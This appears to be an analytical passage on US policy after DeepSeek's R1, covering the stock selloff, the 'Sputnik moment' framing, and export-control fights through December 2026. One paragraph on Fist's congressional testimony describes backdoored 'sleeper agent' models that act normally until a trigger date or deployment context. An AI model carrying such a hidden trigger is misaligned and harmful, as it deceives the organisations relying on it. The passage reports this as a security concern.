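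DeepSeek's cost claim had drawn little reaction outside the industry when V3 came out. Politicians noticed the company when millions of people installed its app and share prices crashed, so Washington was reacting to DeepSeek's commercial impact.

### What investors repriced

Taboga measured the change in prices from the close of trading on Friday 24 January to the close on Monday 27 January, a single trading day.

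| Stock or index | Change (%) |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0 |
| Semiconductor companies worldwide (Datastream index) | −12.0 |
| SOX, the main US semiconductor index | −9.1 |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | −4.2 |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0 |
| Microsoft | −2.1 |
| S&P 500 | −1.5 |
| Amazon | +0.2 |
| Tencent | +1.4 |
| Meta | +1.9 |
| Alibaba | +2.9 |

Nvidia lost about $600 billion in value, the largest one-day loss on record, out of roughly $1 trillion lost by all US stocks, according to Fortune. Nvidia made up around 6.5 percent of the S&P 500 at the time, so its fall alone accounts for about 1.1 percentage points of the index's 1.5 percent drop. Trading was close to normal outside the companies that make or depend on AI chips.

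Taboga warns that these returns are "not estimates of causal effects". Companies were reporting earnings that week, the choice of dates is somewhat arbitrary, and he did not try to separate the effect of R1 from other factors. Other news could have either hidden or inflated R1's effect, so the falls are not a reliable upper limit on it. Prices partly recovered later in the week.

The differences between companies are more informative than the totals. Meta, which builds AI models, gained, and Alphabet and Microsoft lost far less than Nvidia did. If investors had thought China was about to overtake American AI, they should have sold the companies that build models. They seem instead to have concluded that a strong model needed fewer chips than they had assumed, which is bad for a company that sells chips and may be good for one that buys them. This explanation does not involve national security.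 Taboga reads the pattern the same way, though he presents it as an interpretation.

The effect of more efficient models on chip sales depends on how much more people use AI when it gets cheaper. Suppose a task needs a tenth as many chips as before. Demand for chips falls by 90 percent if people do the same number of tasks, stays level if they do ten times as many, and grows if they do more than that. Economists call the last case the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in the nineteenth century that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made this argument during the selloff. Nvidia made a version of it too, saying that running a reasoning model takes a lot of its chips. Nvidia had a commercial interest in saying so, but R1 does write long chains of reasoning before each answer.

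The optimists were right about demand, and the fear behind the selloff was mistaken. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter of 2026. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many models, weekly use rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 7.49 trillion a year later. Taboga calls this the Jevons paradox in practice. That may overstate the role of lower prices, because companies had planned enormous data centers before R1 came out, and the growth might have happened without any fall in price.

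### Where the phrase came from

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, was the first person in this account to use the phrase "Sputnik moment" about DeepSeek. He used it in a conversation with Albergotti more than two weeks before the selloff, when R1 was not yet out and DeepSeek's newest model was V3. He wanted the United States to do everything it could to attract the hundreds of billions of dollars that investors around the world had set aside for AI. OpenAI was a likely recipient of that money, as the Stargate announcement soon showed.

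Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the phrase famous when he posted on Sunday 26 January that "DeepSeek-R1 is AI's Sputnik moment". Hetzner (2025), in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*, reported the post before trading opened on Monday. The word "warns" in that headline is a little misleading, because Andreessen had also called R1 one of the most impressive breakthroughs he had ever seen and a "profound gift to the world". His firm invests in young companies, many of which buy AI from someone else, and a free, high-quality model lowers their costs.

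His colleague Alex Rampell set out what the firm wanted from Washington in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* (Rampell, 2025). The essay begins with the history, including the "expensive crash program" that the federal government launched after Sputnik. Rampell himself recommends low regulatory burdens, open models and more entrepreneurship. By the end, the essay has dropped the crash program, the part of the analogy that the trigger hypothesis depends on.

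The phrase spread anyway. By April it was so common that Fist, in a footnote to his testimony to Congress, cited a Google search for "DeepSeek" and "Sputnik" as evidence of its use.

In 1957 public fear pushed Eisenhower to act faster, but in January 2025 the public's most visible reaction was to download the Chinese app. This difference got less attention than it deserved. People who enjoy a product may still support action against the country that made it, but they are unlikely to demand an emergency program.

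### What Trump said on 27 January

Trump spoke at 5:33 p.m. at his golf resort near Miami, about an hour and a half after the stock market closed. The official transcript, *Remarks at a House Republican Conference Dinner in Miami, Florida* (Trump, 2025), is 20 pages long. DeepSeek takes up a few short paragraphs on page 16, right after Trump boasts that he revoked President Biden's AI rules the week before.

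Trump began with approval, saying he had been reading about a Chinese company with a faster and much cheaper method of AI, "and that's good, because you don't have to spend as much money". He doubted the claim, since nobody really knew whether it was true, but said that if it was, American companies would use the method too and get the same result for less. He then said, in the line that made headlines, that DeepSeek's release should be "a wake-up call for our industries" to be "laser-focused on competing to win". He immediately returned to calling it a positive development, and ended the passage by promising to "unleash our tech companies".

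In that sentence, industry has to wake up and the government's part is to get out of the way. This fits an earlier passage of the speech, in which Trump attacked the Biden administration's subsidies for chip factories, saying the companies had "nothing but money" and needed an incentive instead. He proposed a tariff of 25, 50 or even 100 percent on foreign chips.

Yet the president did not object to very large federal projects as such. Moments after his remarks on DeepSeek, he announced an order to start building an "Iron Dome" missile shield over the United States, but he did not connect a project on that scale with China's AI success. This is better evidence of how he read R1 than "wake-up call", a phrase he could have used to introduce almost any policy.

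Other Republicans sounded more alarmed. Axios' *Johnson bashes China on AI, Trump calls DeepSeek development "positive"* (2025) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson attacked China over AI the same day as Trump's comments. On Tuesday, White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt repeated those comments and blamed the Biden administration, which she said had "sat on their hands" while China developed the model. She also said the National Security Council was looking into possible security concerns.

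Leavitt's accusation that Biden had done too little did not fit well with what the administration's allies were saying. Rampell accused Biden of doing too much by trying to contain AI. Rampell also overstated what Biden had done. The 2023 executive order required developers to report very large training runs, but it did not bar anyone from publishing model weights.

### The case that cheap AI was good news

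Trump, in his comments on cost, and Rampell, in his essay, both treated AI as something Americans buy, so that they gain when its price falls, whoever lowers it. Rampell expected cheap models to lead to a surge of new applications, and he listed products already running on other companies' models, such as an AI nurse and software for lawyers. The economist Acemoglu (2025) was more guarded about the episode but thought the American AI industry arguably needed shaking up.

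*DeepSeek* (Froman, 2025) collects the views of fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations, the New York think tank Froman heads. One of them, Sebastian Mallaby, dined with machine learning scientists on the night of the selloff and found them excited about R1. The academics among them had plenty of ideas but no money to test them, and an efficient model might let them compete again.

This argument implies light regulation and support for open models. It holds up well as economics, and the growth in AI use since then supports it. But it doesn't settle who leads in AI, which might matter for a reason Rampell gave in his own essay. He worried that an adversary who controlled the models people relied on could distort their answers without anyone noticing. Anyone who takes that risk seriously has some reason to worry about millions of Americans using a Chinese model, however cheap it is.

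### The fight over export controls

The argument over chips had the most direct consequences for policy. DeepSeek had built a strong model despite American export controls, and people drew opposite lessons from this.

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), a think-tank commentary published two days after the selloff, argues that the controls backfired. Chinese engineers who can't get enough computing power have to find ways to do more with less, while American engineers with unlimited access have little reason to use it carefully. Once China also makes its own leading-edge chips, the commentary argues, it will have both the hardware and the more efficient methods. A black market in controlled chips and the ease of renting computing power in other countries had already weakened the controls. The commentary recommends narrower controls and an effort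 to "outrun the competition" through domestic investment and friendly regulation. Brookings discloses that it receives general donations from Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, and denies that they influenced the piece.

Kat Duffy, another of the fellows Froman asked, extended the argument to other countries. She thought most of them wanted useful AI quickly and cheaply, and that American pressure might make China the leading supplier.

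The evidence for the first step is good. DeepSeek's engineers arranged their training around the slow links of the H800, and Sebastian Elbaum, also a fellow at the Council, thought that scarcity probably drove some of their gains. The evidence for the rest is weaker. Showing that the controls helped China would require comparing DeepSeek with the same company given all the chips it wanted, and its founder had wanted more. DeepSeek's H800s also date from before BIS closed the loophole in its first rules, so R1 is a better test of those rules than of the stricter ones that replaced them.

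Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued the opposite in a 29 January essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He said efficiency gains are normal because the field is "constantly coming up with ideas, large and small" that make AI more effective or efficient (quoted by the programmer Willison, 2025). On this view, DeepSeek's saving was expected and came at about the expected time. Amodei described its model as close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older, at a good deal less cost (quoted in Kowatek, *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*).

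Amodei argued that R1 looked so close to OpenAI's o1 because reasoning models were new. Early in a new method, a small amount of computing produces a large improvement, so several companies can reach a similar level at about the same time. He called this a "crossover point", and PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* quotes his prediction that it would "rapidly cease to be true" as companies spent more on the method. After that, he argued, the company with the most chips would pull ahead and chip controls would matter more than before, so they should be kept and strengthened.

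Amodei's company competes with DeepSeek. He had already called for tighter controls a few weeks earlier, in an article with Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, so R1 did not lead him to that position. A LessWrong commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* asked whether he was deliberately playing down R1-Zero, the version that had learned to reason without examples. If American labs had not already known that this worked, DeepSeek had done more than match their work at lower cost.

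His forecast has a mixed record. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag for DeepSeek in 2026 is about the same as Fist's for V3 at the end of 2024, so the gap had neither closed nor clearly widened. Several companies could still make good reasoning models a year and a half later, which counts against "rapidly". One was the Chinese company Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3 came close to the frontier in July 2026. Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, nevertheless took the weaker showing of DeepSeek's 2026 model as a sign that the controls were working.

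Either side could probably fit any result to its view. A Chinese lag can show that the controls work or that they were unnecessary, and a Chinese advance can show that they failed or that they were too weak. In January 2025 Rush Doshi, who directs the Council's China strategy work, described the two camps as "downplayers", who suspected that DeepSeek had a hidden supply of advanced chips, and "hypers", who thought it had overcome the shortage. He thought it was too early to weaken the controls, because DeepSeek had almost certainly benefited from enforcement gaps that the government could close. His colleague Michael Horowitz expected less of them. He said export controls "generally just buy you time", which a country then has to use by investing.

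### Was the lead slipping away?

The trigger hypothesis depends on people having believed that the United States was losing, and some did. The Diplomat's *China’s DeepSeek Is America’s AI Sputnik Moment* (2025) describes R1 as "now as good as leading U.S. AI models" despite using a tiny fraction of the chips. Hetzner thought China might be about to overtake the United States. Zakaria, in *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment*, called the episode "in some ways a much bigger deal than Sputnik". The Soviet Union had beaten the Americans in one government program, and few people thought its economy was more advanced, whereas DeepSeek was a private company.

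Zakaria's comparison is the best argument on this side. If China could produce DeepSeek without a state program, it could probably produce similar labs, and it soon appeared to have done so. Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, writes in *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* that three other Chinese labs announced models before the Lunar New Year in late January and claimed they could match o1. He suspects that Beijing coordinated the releases but gives no evidence, and companies often hurry to publish before a holiday or after a competitor does.

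Atalan argued that R1 was "not a Sputnik moment, yet", because it ran on American hardware and because the AI race consists of many small steps. He thought the next Chinese breakthrough might qualify if Washington did nothing. He recommended steps including more AI infrastructure, tax credits for open models, more narrowly targeted controls and better enforcement against smuggling. He also briefly recommended investing in "ambitious programs targeting advanced AI (such as AGI)", without naming an agency or a sum. This was the closest this part of the debate came to proposing a state AGI program.

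Many others thought the panic was the mistake. Albergotti called it a mass hallucination. He wrote that people in the industry had watched DeepSeek with admiration for most of a year, and they all knew China was not far behind. Demand for AI already exceeded supply, so a more efficient model would not make data centers useless. Reason's *Is This New Chinese AI a 'Sputnik Moment'?* (2025) reports that Andrew Mayne, who used to work at OpenAI, instead called R1 a "Buran moment", after the Soviet copy of the American space shuttle. RUSI also saw "few meaningful parallels" with Sputnik.

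Analysts at the investment firm Wedbush made the argument most relevant to a state program. They conceded that R1 was impressive, but said the big American technology companies were focused on the "endgame" of AGI, with infrastructure that DeepSeek could not come close to matching. If private companies are already racing to AGI with their own money, the government has much less reason to start a project. The companies reacted quickly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on the day of the selloff that he would bring forward some releases, and Meta reportedly set up four "war rooms" of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had done it.

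People who thought the panic was overdone mostly wanted the country to keep building. Albergotti also proposed one federal measure, public funding of computing power for university researchers, so that the next DeepSeek might come from an American campus. He expected R1 to change "probably nothing" in the industry, though he thought it might bring calls for tighter chip rules. He also speculated that there might one day be a "Manhattan Project-like" program, but its purpose would be to keep research papers secret until they were safe to publish, not to build anything.

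A year later, this reading looked like the best of the five as a market forecast. Siegler (2026), in *DeepSought*, described the episode as more of a hiccup, a "Sputnik Moment" that "sputtered". The reading is less obviously right about competition with China, because Chinese labs could have kept closing in even if the selloff was an overreaction to one day's news.

Few of the participants seem to have changed their minds. Lehane had wanted investment, Amodei stronger controls and Andreessen's firm lighter regulation, and each took R1 as another reason for the same thing. Surprises of this kind seem to make people push existing proposals harder. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had proposed a Manhattan Project only two months earlier, but that proposal played little part in the week's argument.

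### What Congress heard in April 2025

On 8 April 2025, eleven weeks after R1, the research subcommittee of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology held a hearing called "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive". Fist's written testimony shows which arguments had lasted long enough to reach lawmakers. But he was one witness and tailored his testimony to a committee that oversees research agencies, so it is weak evidence of what the members believed.

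Fist called the Sputnik analogy "rhetorically powerful, but technically misleading", for reasons beyond DeepSeek's lag. The Soviets kept their rocket technology secret, while anyone could download DeepSeek's models. Sputnik was also built from Soviet technology, while DeepSeek used Nvidia's chips and ideas from American research.

He supported the chip controls. He thought they had gaps and flaws but were the "main — and perhaps only — obstacle" to China's drawing level in AI. DeepSeek's reliance on American chips gave Washington leverage, and he didn't think R1 was a reason to give it up.

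Fist told Congress that what Andreessen had called a gift was a security risk. He said that someone could build a hidden flaw, or "backdoor", into a model, and that there was no good way to detect it. He cited Anthropic's research on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a certain date or until they are used inside a particular organization. He did not think this was an acute threat while people only used Chinese models as chatbots, but he thought it would become one when companies let the models act on their own.

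Fist worried that American AI companies would lose customers to DeepSeek. By his figures, people used DeepSeek's app more than 800 million times in March, against 5 billion for ChatGPT. Developers had downloaded its open models over 12 million times, half as often as Meta's. Large organizations are slow to approve new software, so they may keep the first open model they choose for years.

His proposals to the subcommittee were numerous and mostly modest in cost:

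- the federal team for assessing foreign models, perhaps at NIST
- prizes for American open models, from agencies that had offered more than $60 million in prizes of all kinds in 2024
- a large research program, on the model of the Human Genome Project, to understand how AI models reach their outputs
- highly secure data centers run as pilots by the Department of Energy, and faster permits for private ones on federal land
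- a database of foreign scientists worth recruiting

The genome project cost about $3 billion over 13 years, so a similar program for AI would be far smaller than the Manhattan Project or Apollo, and it would aim to understand AI systems rather than build AGI. Fist cited the median age of the scientists and engineers on those two projects, 25 for the Manhattan Project and 28 for Apollo, compared with more than 45 for federal scientists today. He argued that the government needed younger people who had worked on frontier models, and he wanted them to study systems that others had built.

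## Chip export controls after R1: tightened, relaxed and contested again

On 8 April 2025, Fist told Congress that chip controls were the main obstacle to China catching up in AI. The Trump administration tightened them the next day. Three months later it reversed that decision, and by the end of the year it had agreed to let Nvidia sell China a much stronger chip than the one it had blocked. Most changes between May 2025 and November 2026 favored more sales, but in November 2026 the administration tightened the rules again.

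The controls were already in place, so an administration that saw R1 as an emergency would probably have used them early and kept them tight.

### How license requirements and the Entity List work

A license requirement makes a sale illegal unless BIS approves it beforehand. BIS decides which chips need a license mostly by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a license to be sold to China. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800. Nvidia designed the H20 to score just under 2,400, one of the lower cutoffs BIS applies to weaker chips.

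Whether a license requirement amounts to a ban depends on how BIS treats applications. Under a "presumption of denial" it refuses nearly all of them, while under case-by-case review it may approve many. By switching between these policies, the government can open or close a market without changing any technical limit. BIS can also notify a single company by letter that a particular product now needs a license. The letter takes effect immediately, without a published rule or public comment period.

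The Entity List restricts named buyers. A committee of officials from several departments votes on whether to add an organization, and BIS then publishes the name. American suppliers then need a license to sell to that organization, usually for anything that falls under US export rules, including ordinary servers and software. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) calls this a soft blacklist because the licenses are hard to get.

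A listing would affect DeepSeek less than the word "blacklist" suggests. Suppliers already needed a license to sell advanced chips to any buyer in China. A listing would cut the company off from less advanced American products and deter some business partners. It would not stop anyone from downloading DeepSeek's models, because the list only limits what suppliers may send to the company.

The main decisions after R1 were these:

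| Date | Decision | Legal instrument | Effect on Chinese access |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | H20 needs a license for China | Letter to Nvidia | Tighter |
| May 2025 | BIS stops enforcing the AI diffusion framework | Announcement | Looser, mainly through third countries |
| July 2025 | H20 sales may resume | Promise to grant licenses | Looser |
| August 2025 | Government takes 15 percent of H20 revenue from China | Deal with the companies | Looser, at a price |
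| December 2025 | Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved Chinese buyers | Presidential announcement, then case-by-case licensing | Looser |
| June 2026 (reported) | DeepSeek stays off the Entity List | None | Unchanged |
| 19 November 2026 | Overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies need licenses | Interim final rule | Tighter |
| 3 December 2026 | Negotiators clear three chip bills for the defense package | Not yet law | Tighter if passed |

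### The H20 letter and the April license requirement

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was still tightening the rules in the week before R1. On 16 January 2025 it published *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which set out new checks for the factories that make and package advanced chips. On 20 January, the day DeepSeek released R1, Trump ordered a review of the whole export control system. He was very unlikely to have been reacting to R1, which almost nobody in Washington had noticed yet.

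Nine days later, the leaders of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which monitors competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Michael Waltz, the national security adviser. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, asked him to use the review to consider controls on the H20 and similar chips. They gave DeepSeek as their reason, writing that its model had "made extensive use" of the H20.

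That claim was probably wrong, at least about training. DeepSeek reported training V3 and R1 on the H800, which BIS had already restricted in October 2023, so a control on the H20 could not have prevented the training run that alarmed the lawmakers. Their request could still make sense, because DeepSeek may well have owned H20s too, and those chips are good at running finished models.

The government did what they asked within eleven weeks. On 9 April it told Nvidia that exporting the H20 to China would require a license, and Nvidia disclosed this on 15 April. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and did not mention DeepSeek. Nvidia had made H20s for a market it could no longer reach, and took a multibillion-dollar inventory charge. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues,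 2026) cites the charge as a sign of how much the requirement disrupted the trade.

On 16 April, the day after Nvidia's disclosure, the House committee sent Nvidia a letter about DeepSeek's possible use of its chips. It also published a report on DeepSeek that month. According to ML Strategies (2025), a Washington lobbying firm, the report recommended stronger export controls and rewards for insiders who report violations. It also urged agencies to "prevent and prepare for strategic surprise related to advanced AI" and called for the Commerce Department to monitor China's progress toward highly advanced systems. This comes close to the fear behind the trigger hypothesis, but the committee recommended monitoring, faster adoption of AI and better enforcement, and did not take up a recent official proposal for a Manhattan Project.

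R1 probably hastened the H20 decision, since the lawmakers cited R1 when they called for restrictions on the chip, and the government imposed them soon afterwards. But the H20 was an obvious next target after the H800. The administration was also at the height of a tariff fight with China in April 2025, which gave it reasons unrelated to AI to put pressure on Beijing.

### Why the administration reopened the market

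In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce Biden's AI diffusion framework. An analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), links the decision to protests from industry and American allies. The dispute began before R1 came out, as Nvidia had publicly attacked the framework a week earlier. BIS promised a replacement but did not say what it would contain.

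Two months later, in mid-July, Nvidia said the government had assured it of licenses to sell the H20 in China again. Commerce Secretary Lutnick connected the decision to a trade deal in which China would resume supplying rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers badly needed. Officials also argued that Chinese developers should stay dependent on American chips. In August Trump confirmed that the government would take 15 percent of the revenue from the H20 and from a comparable AMD chip. This was a strange use of export controls, which exist to protect national security, because taking a share of the revenue does not make a sale less dangerous. Critics pointed out that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that the export control law bars fees for license applications.

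In December 2025 Trump went much further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with the government taking 25 percent. By BIS's measure, the H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20 and more than three times the limit above which a chip needs a license. BIS moved applications for chips of this class to case-by-case review. The administration kept its ban on Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell.

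Nvidia's lobbying and the trade talks explain the H200 approval better than anything DeepSeek did. Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed a trade truce at the end of October. *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion piece in The Business Times, says that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, met Trump while Congress was considering the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips. Congress then dropped the act from that year's defense bill, and the approval followed within weeks. Nvidia had also reportedly given $25 million toward the new White House ballroom some months before the approval. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has raised the matter, but the timing does not prove that the gift influenced the decision.

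Less than a year after R1, the government's H200 decision relaxed the embargo that DeepSeek's founder had complained about. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that R1 had frightened the administration.

There was a serious argument for letting Nvidia sell in China. If it cannot, its Chinese rival Huawei gets a large home market to itself, where it can build up production and improve its chips. Jin and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that restrictions redirect Chinese effort. They counted "forks", the copies programmers make of a project to work on it, in the weeks around major American policy events. Weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project for Chinese-linked language model projects and by 0.012 for American-linked ones. The Chinese increase is small, about one extra fork per project every seven weeks, and many things besides export controls were drawing Chinese programmers to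 open models in those years. The finding is consistent with the Huawei argument but supports it only weakly, because it concerns software rather than chip purchases.

The reopening produced few sales. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that Nvidia received H200 licenses in May 2026 and saw little interest. In the second quarter, H200 sales in China made up less than 1 percent of its data center revenue. Beijing had been discouraging Chinese companies from relying on Nvidia since the previous summer, which probably weakened demand more than any American rule did. By November Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 in China. The reopening is therefore better evidence of the administration's intentions than of the supply of chips to Chinese labs.

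Moolenaar kept citing DeepSeek to argue against loosening the controls. ANI's *US lawmaker flags Nvidia tech use by China's PLA* reported that he wrote to Lutnick in January 2026, alleging that DeepSeek had used Nvidia products that later reached the Chinese military. His letter did not reverse the H200 decision.

### DeepSeek and the Entity List

Adding DeepSeek to the Entity List was the most direct step Washington could have taken against the company. In 2025 the committee that handles additions approved listing DeepSeek, the memory chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies. Stan, relaying a Reuters report of 17 June 2026, writes that the administration then held off on publishing the names to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing.

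A listing normally follows soon after such a vote, so the delay was a political choice. A senior State Department official had already told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations. That charge would have applied even if DeepSeek's model had been mediocre, but officials would have been much less likely to investigate the company if R1 had not made it famous. The proposed listing is probably the clearest case of R1 leading officials to propose something they otherwise would not have.

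The refusal to list the Chinese companies is also the clearest case of trade policy stopping an export control. Trump traveled to China in 2026, and Xi came to Washington in September. Meanwhile, agencies acted against DeepSeek in ways that did not harm the trade talks, such as banning its models from government devices. In November 2026, lawmakers were still criticizing Lutnick over the refusal, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers push for tougher curbs on advanced AI chip exports*.

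An administration can believe that a company is a threat and still value a tariff deal more than blacklisting it. DeepSeek's success was not enough to get the company blacklisted, which is awkward for the trigger hypothesis because blacklisting is about the easiest hostile step Washington could take.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could often rent one. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips as the rules on China tightened. Companies there built data centers and sold computing time to Chinese customers. In October 2023 BIS had restricted exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but it did not say whether this covered renting. Its older guidance on cloud computing implied that renting was legal, because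 the provider ships nothing to the customer. After BIS gave up on the diffusion framework in May 2025, it did not replace it for eighteen months.

The replacement came on 15 November 2026 and took effect four days later. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center, in any country, that they know provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies based in China (including Macau) or in other countries under an American arms embargo. That limit equals about 760 H200s, at 15,800 TPP each. The 2,048 H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3 total about 32 million TPP, nearly three times the limit, so a Chinese lab would need a licensed data center to rent a cluster of that size abroad.

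WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the limit is low, since Biden's framework would have exempted orders more than twice as large from licensing. The new rule is looser in other respects, removing Biden's worldwide license requirement and his controls on exporting the weights of advanced AI models.

Several features make the rule hard to avoid:

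- Linked data centers count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading a customer's work across sites.
- The rule covers chips already abroad. An operator who starts serving a large Chinese customer with chips bought years ago needs a license too, and data centers that already do so have 90 days to get one.
- If a data center won't say who its customers are, the exporter must assume the worst.
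- Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licenses for advanced chips whatever the use, with an exception for American companies operating there.

The rule exempts computing that only powers recommendations, such as suggestions on shopping sites and social media. BIS will consider license applications case by case, so a future administration could approve a lot of renting without changing the rule.

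Its legal basis is uncertain. BIS had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give the Commerce Department power over remote access to chips, which suggests it doubted that it already had that power. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law. BIS now says the 2023 rule always covered some of this renting, where a Chinese company bought the chips or used more than half of a data center's computing. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS tells companies that read the old rule more narrowly to report themselves.

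The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. The announcement does not mention DeepSeek. "Super intelligence" in the title is the administration's new term for AI in general, so the rule has no connection to an AGI program. The problem was several years old, and the Biden administration had tried to solve it before R1 came out.

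The rule's timing owes more to a scandal at Nvidia. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal, since BIS acted days after Huang resigned. But the rule runs to well over a hundred pages, too long to have been written in a few days, and The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes it as "long-awaited". The scandal seems to have settled an argument inside the government. Lutnick's Commerce Department evidently did not want credit for the rule, since BIS took the unusual step of announcing that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. WilmerHale reads the announcement as a sign that the agencies had disagreed about issuing the rule.

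### The chip bills and Nvidia's chief executive

Congress had meanwhile been working on bills that would take some of these decisions away from the president.

| Bill | What it would do | Progress by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, limit remote access, and give Congress a say over licenses | House committee approved it 42–2 in January; cleared for the defense package |
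| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | House committee approved a version 42–0 in March; cleared for the defense package |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict chipmaking tools for China, and apply American controls to their companies if they refuse | Cleared for the defense package, after some softening |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department license the remote use of controlled chips | Passed the House; not among the three cleared |

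The annual defense bill is an attractive place to attach other measures because Congress has passed one every year for half a century. By mid-July 2026 lawmakers had moved to add three of the chip measures to it, and Chow (2026) reported China's objections in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The version the House had passed contained no comparable measures, so the outcome depended on the final negotiations between the two chambers.

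Most of the AI industry lobbied against the bills, with Anthropic the main exception. A trade association whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google wrote to congressional leaders in September that tracking devices would make foreign customers distrust American products. The Dutch government objected to the MATCH Act on behalf of ASML, which makes the most important chipmaking machines.

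The industry had won the same fight a year earlier, when Nvidia led the campaign to strip the GAIN AI Act from the 2025 defense bill with White House support, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored that act and the Senate's version of AI OVERWATCH, says Nvidia spent $5 million against him.

Nvidia lost much of its influence in November 2026. Jensen Huang resigned after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman whom US officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore that the US government suspects of helping China get restricted chips. Beijing denies she is a spy, and Jensen Huang has said he never believed she was. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who had criticized China over DeepSeek on the day of the 2025 selloff,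 said a consensus was forming in Congress to limit chip exports.

Huang was out for only eleven days. Nvidia's chair had said that the board "does not intend" to bring him back, Nolan (2026) reported in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*. Trump then publicly called for his return, and the board voted unanimously on 23 November to reinstate him. Trump cited his attorney general's assurance that nothing showed Huang had broken the law, Orton (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*.

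Congress remained concerned after Huang's return. House committees questioned him in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December, and the Senate Banking Committee questioned him at a televised hearing two days later. He told the senators he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said the company had obeyed the law. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) quotes his admission that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics". Nvidia had previously argued that tracking its chips might not be technically feasible, but three days before the Senate hearing it announced that customers outside the United States who rent out its chips would have to install software that can locate the chips.

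The smuggling evidence and the scandal explain the bills' progress better than DeepSeek does. All four bills were under way before the scandal, and two had cleared a House committee almost unanimously. Nvidia's opposition, backed by the White House, had defeated a similar measure in 2025, when R1 was much more recent. The inquiry into how the Chinese company Moonshot obtained its chips gave supporters another argument in 2026. Republicans also had reason to hurry, because Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and would write their own version.

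The bills would constrain the president less than their supporters suggest. Trump already opposes selling Blackwell chips to China, so the 18-month ban would mostly turn his current policy into law. As introduced in the House, the provision on licenses would give Congress 30 days to block a sale by enacting a joint resolution, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). A president who wanted the sale could veto the resolution and presumably would, as Trump did with three resolutions on arms sales in 2019. The Chip Security Act would probably change more, since nobody now has a reliable record of where exported chips end up.

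On 3 December, shortly before he opened Huang's hearing, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to put the three bills in the package. Congress had not voted on the package by 4 December, and the White House could still lobby for changes. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that Scott's committee had authorized a subpoena for Lutnick in case he did not agree to testify on 17 December.

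## Bans on using DeepSeek, from single agencies to the whole civilian government

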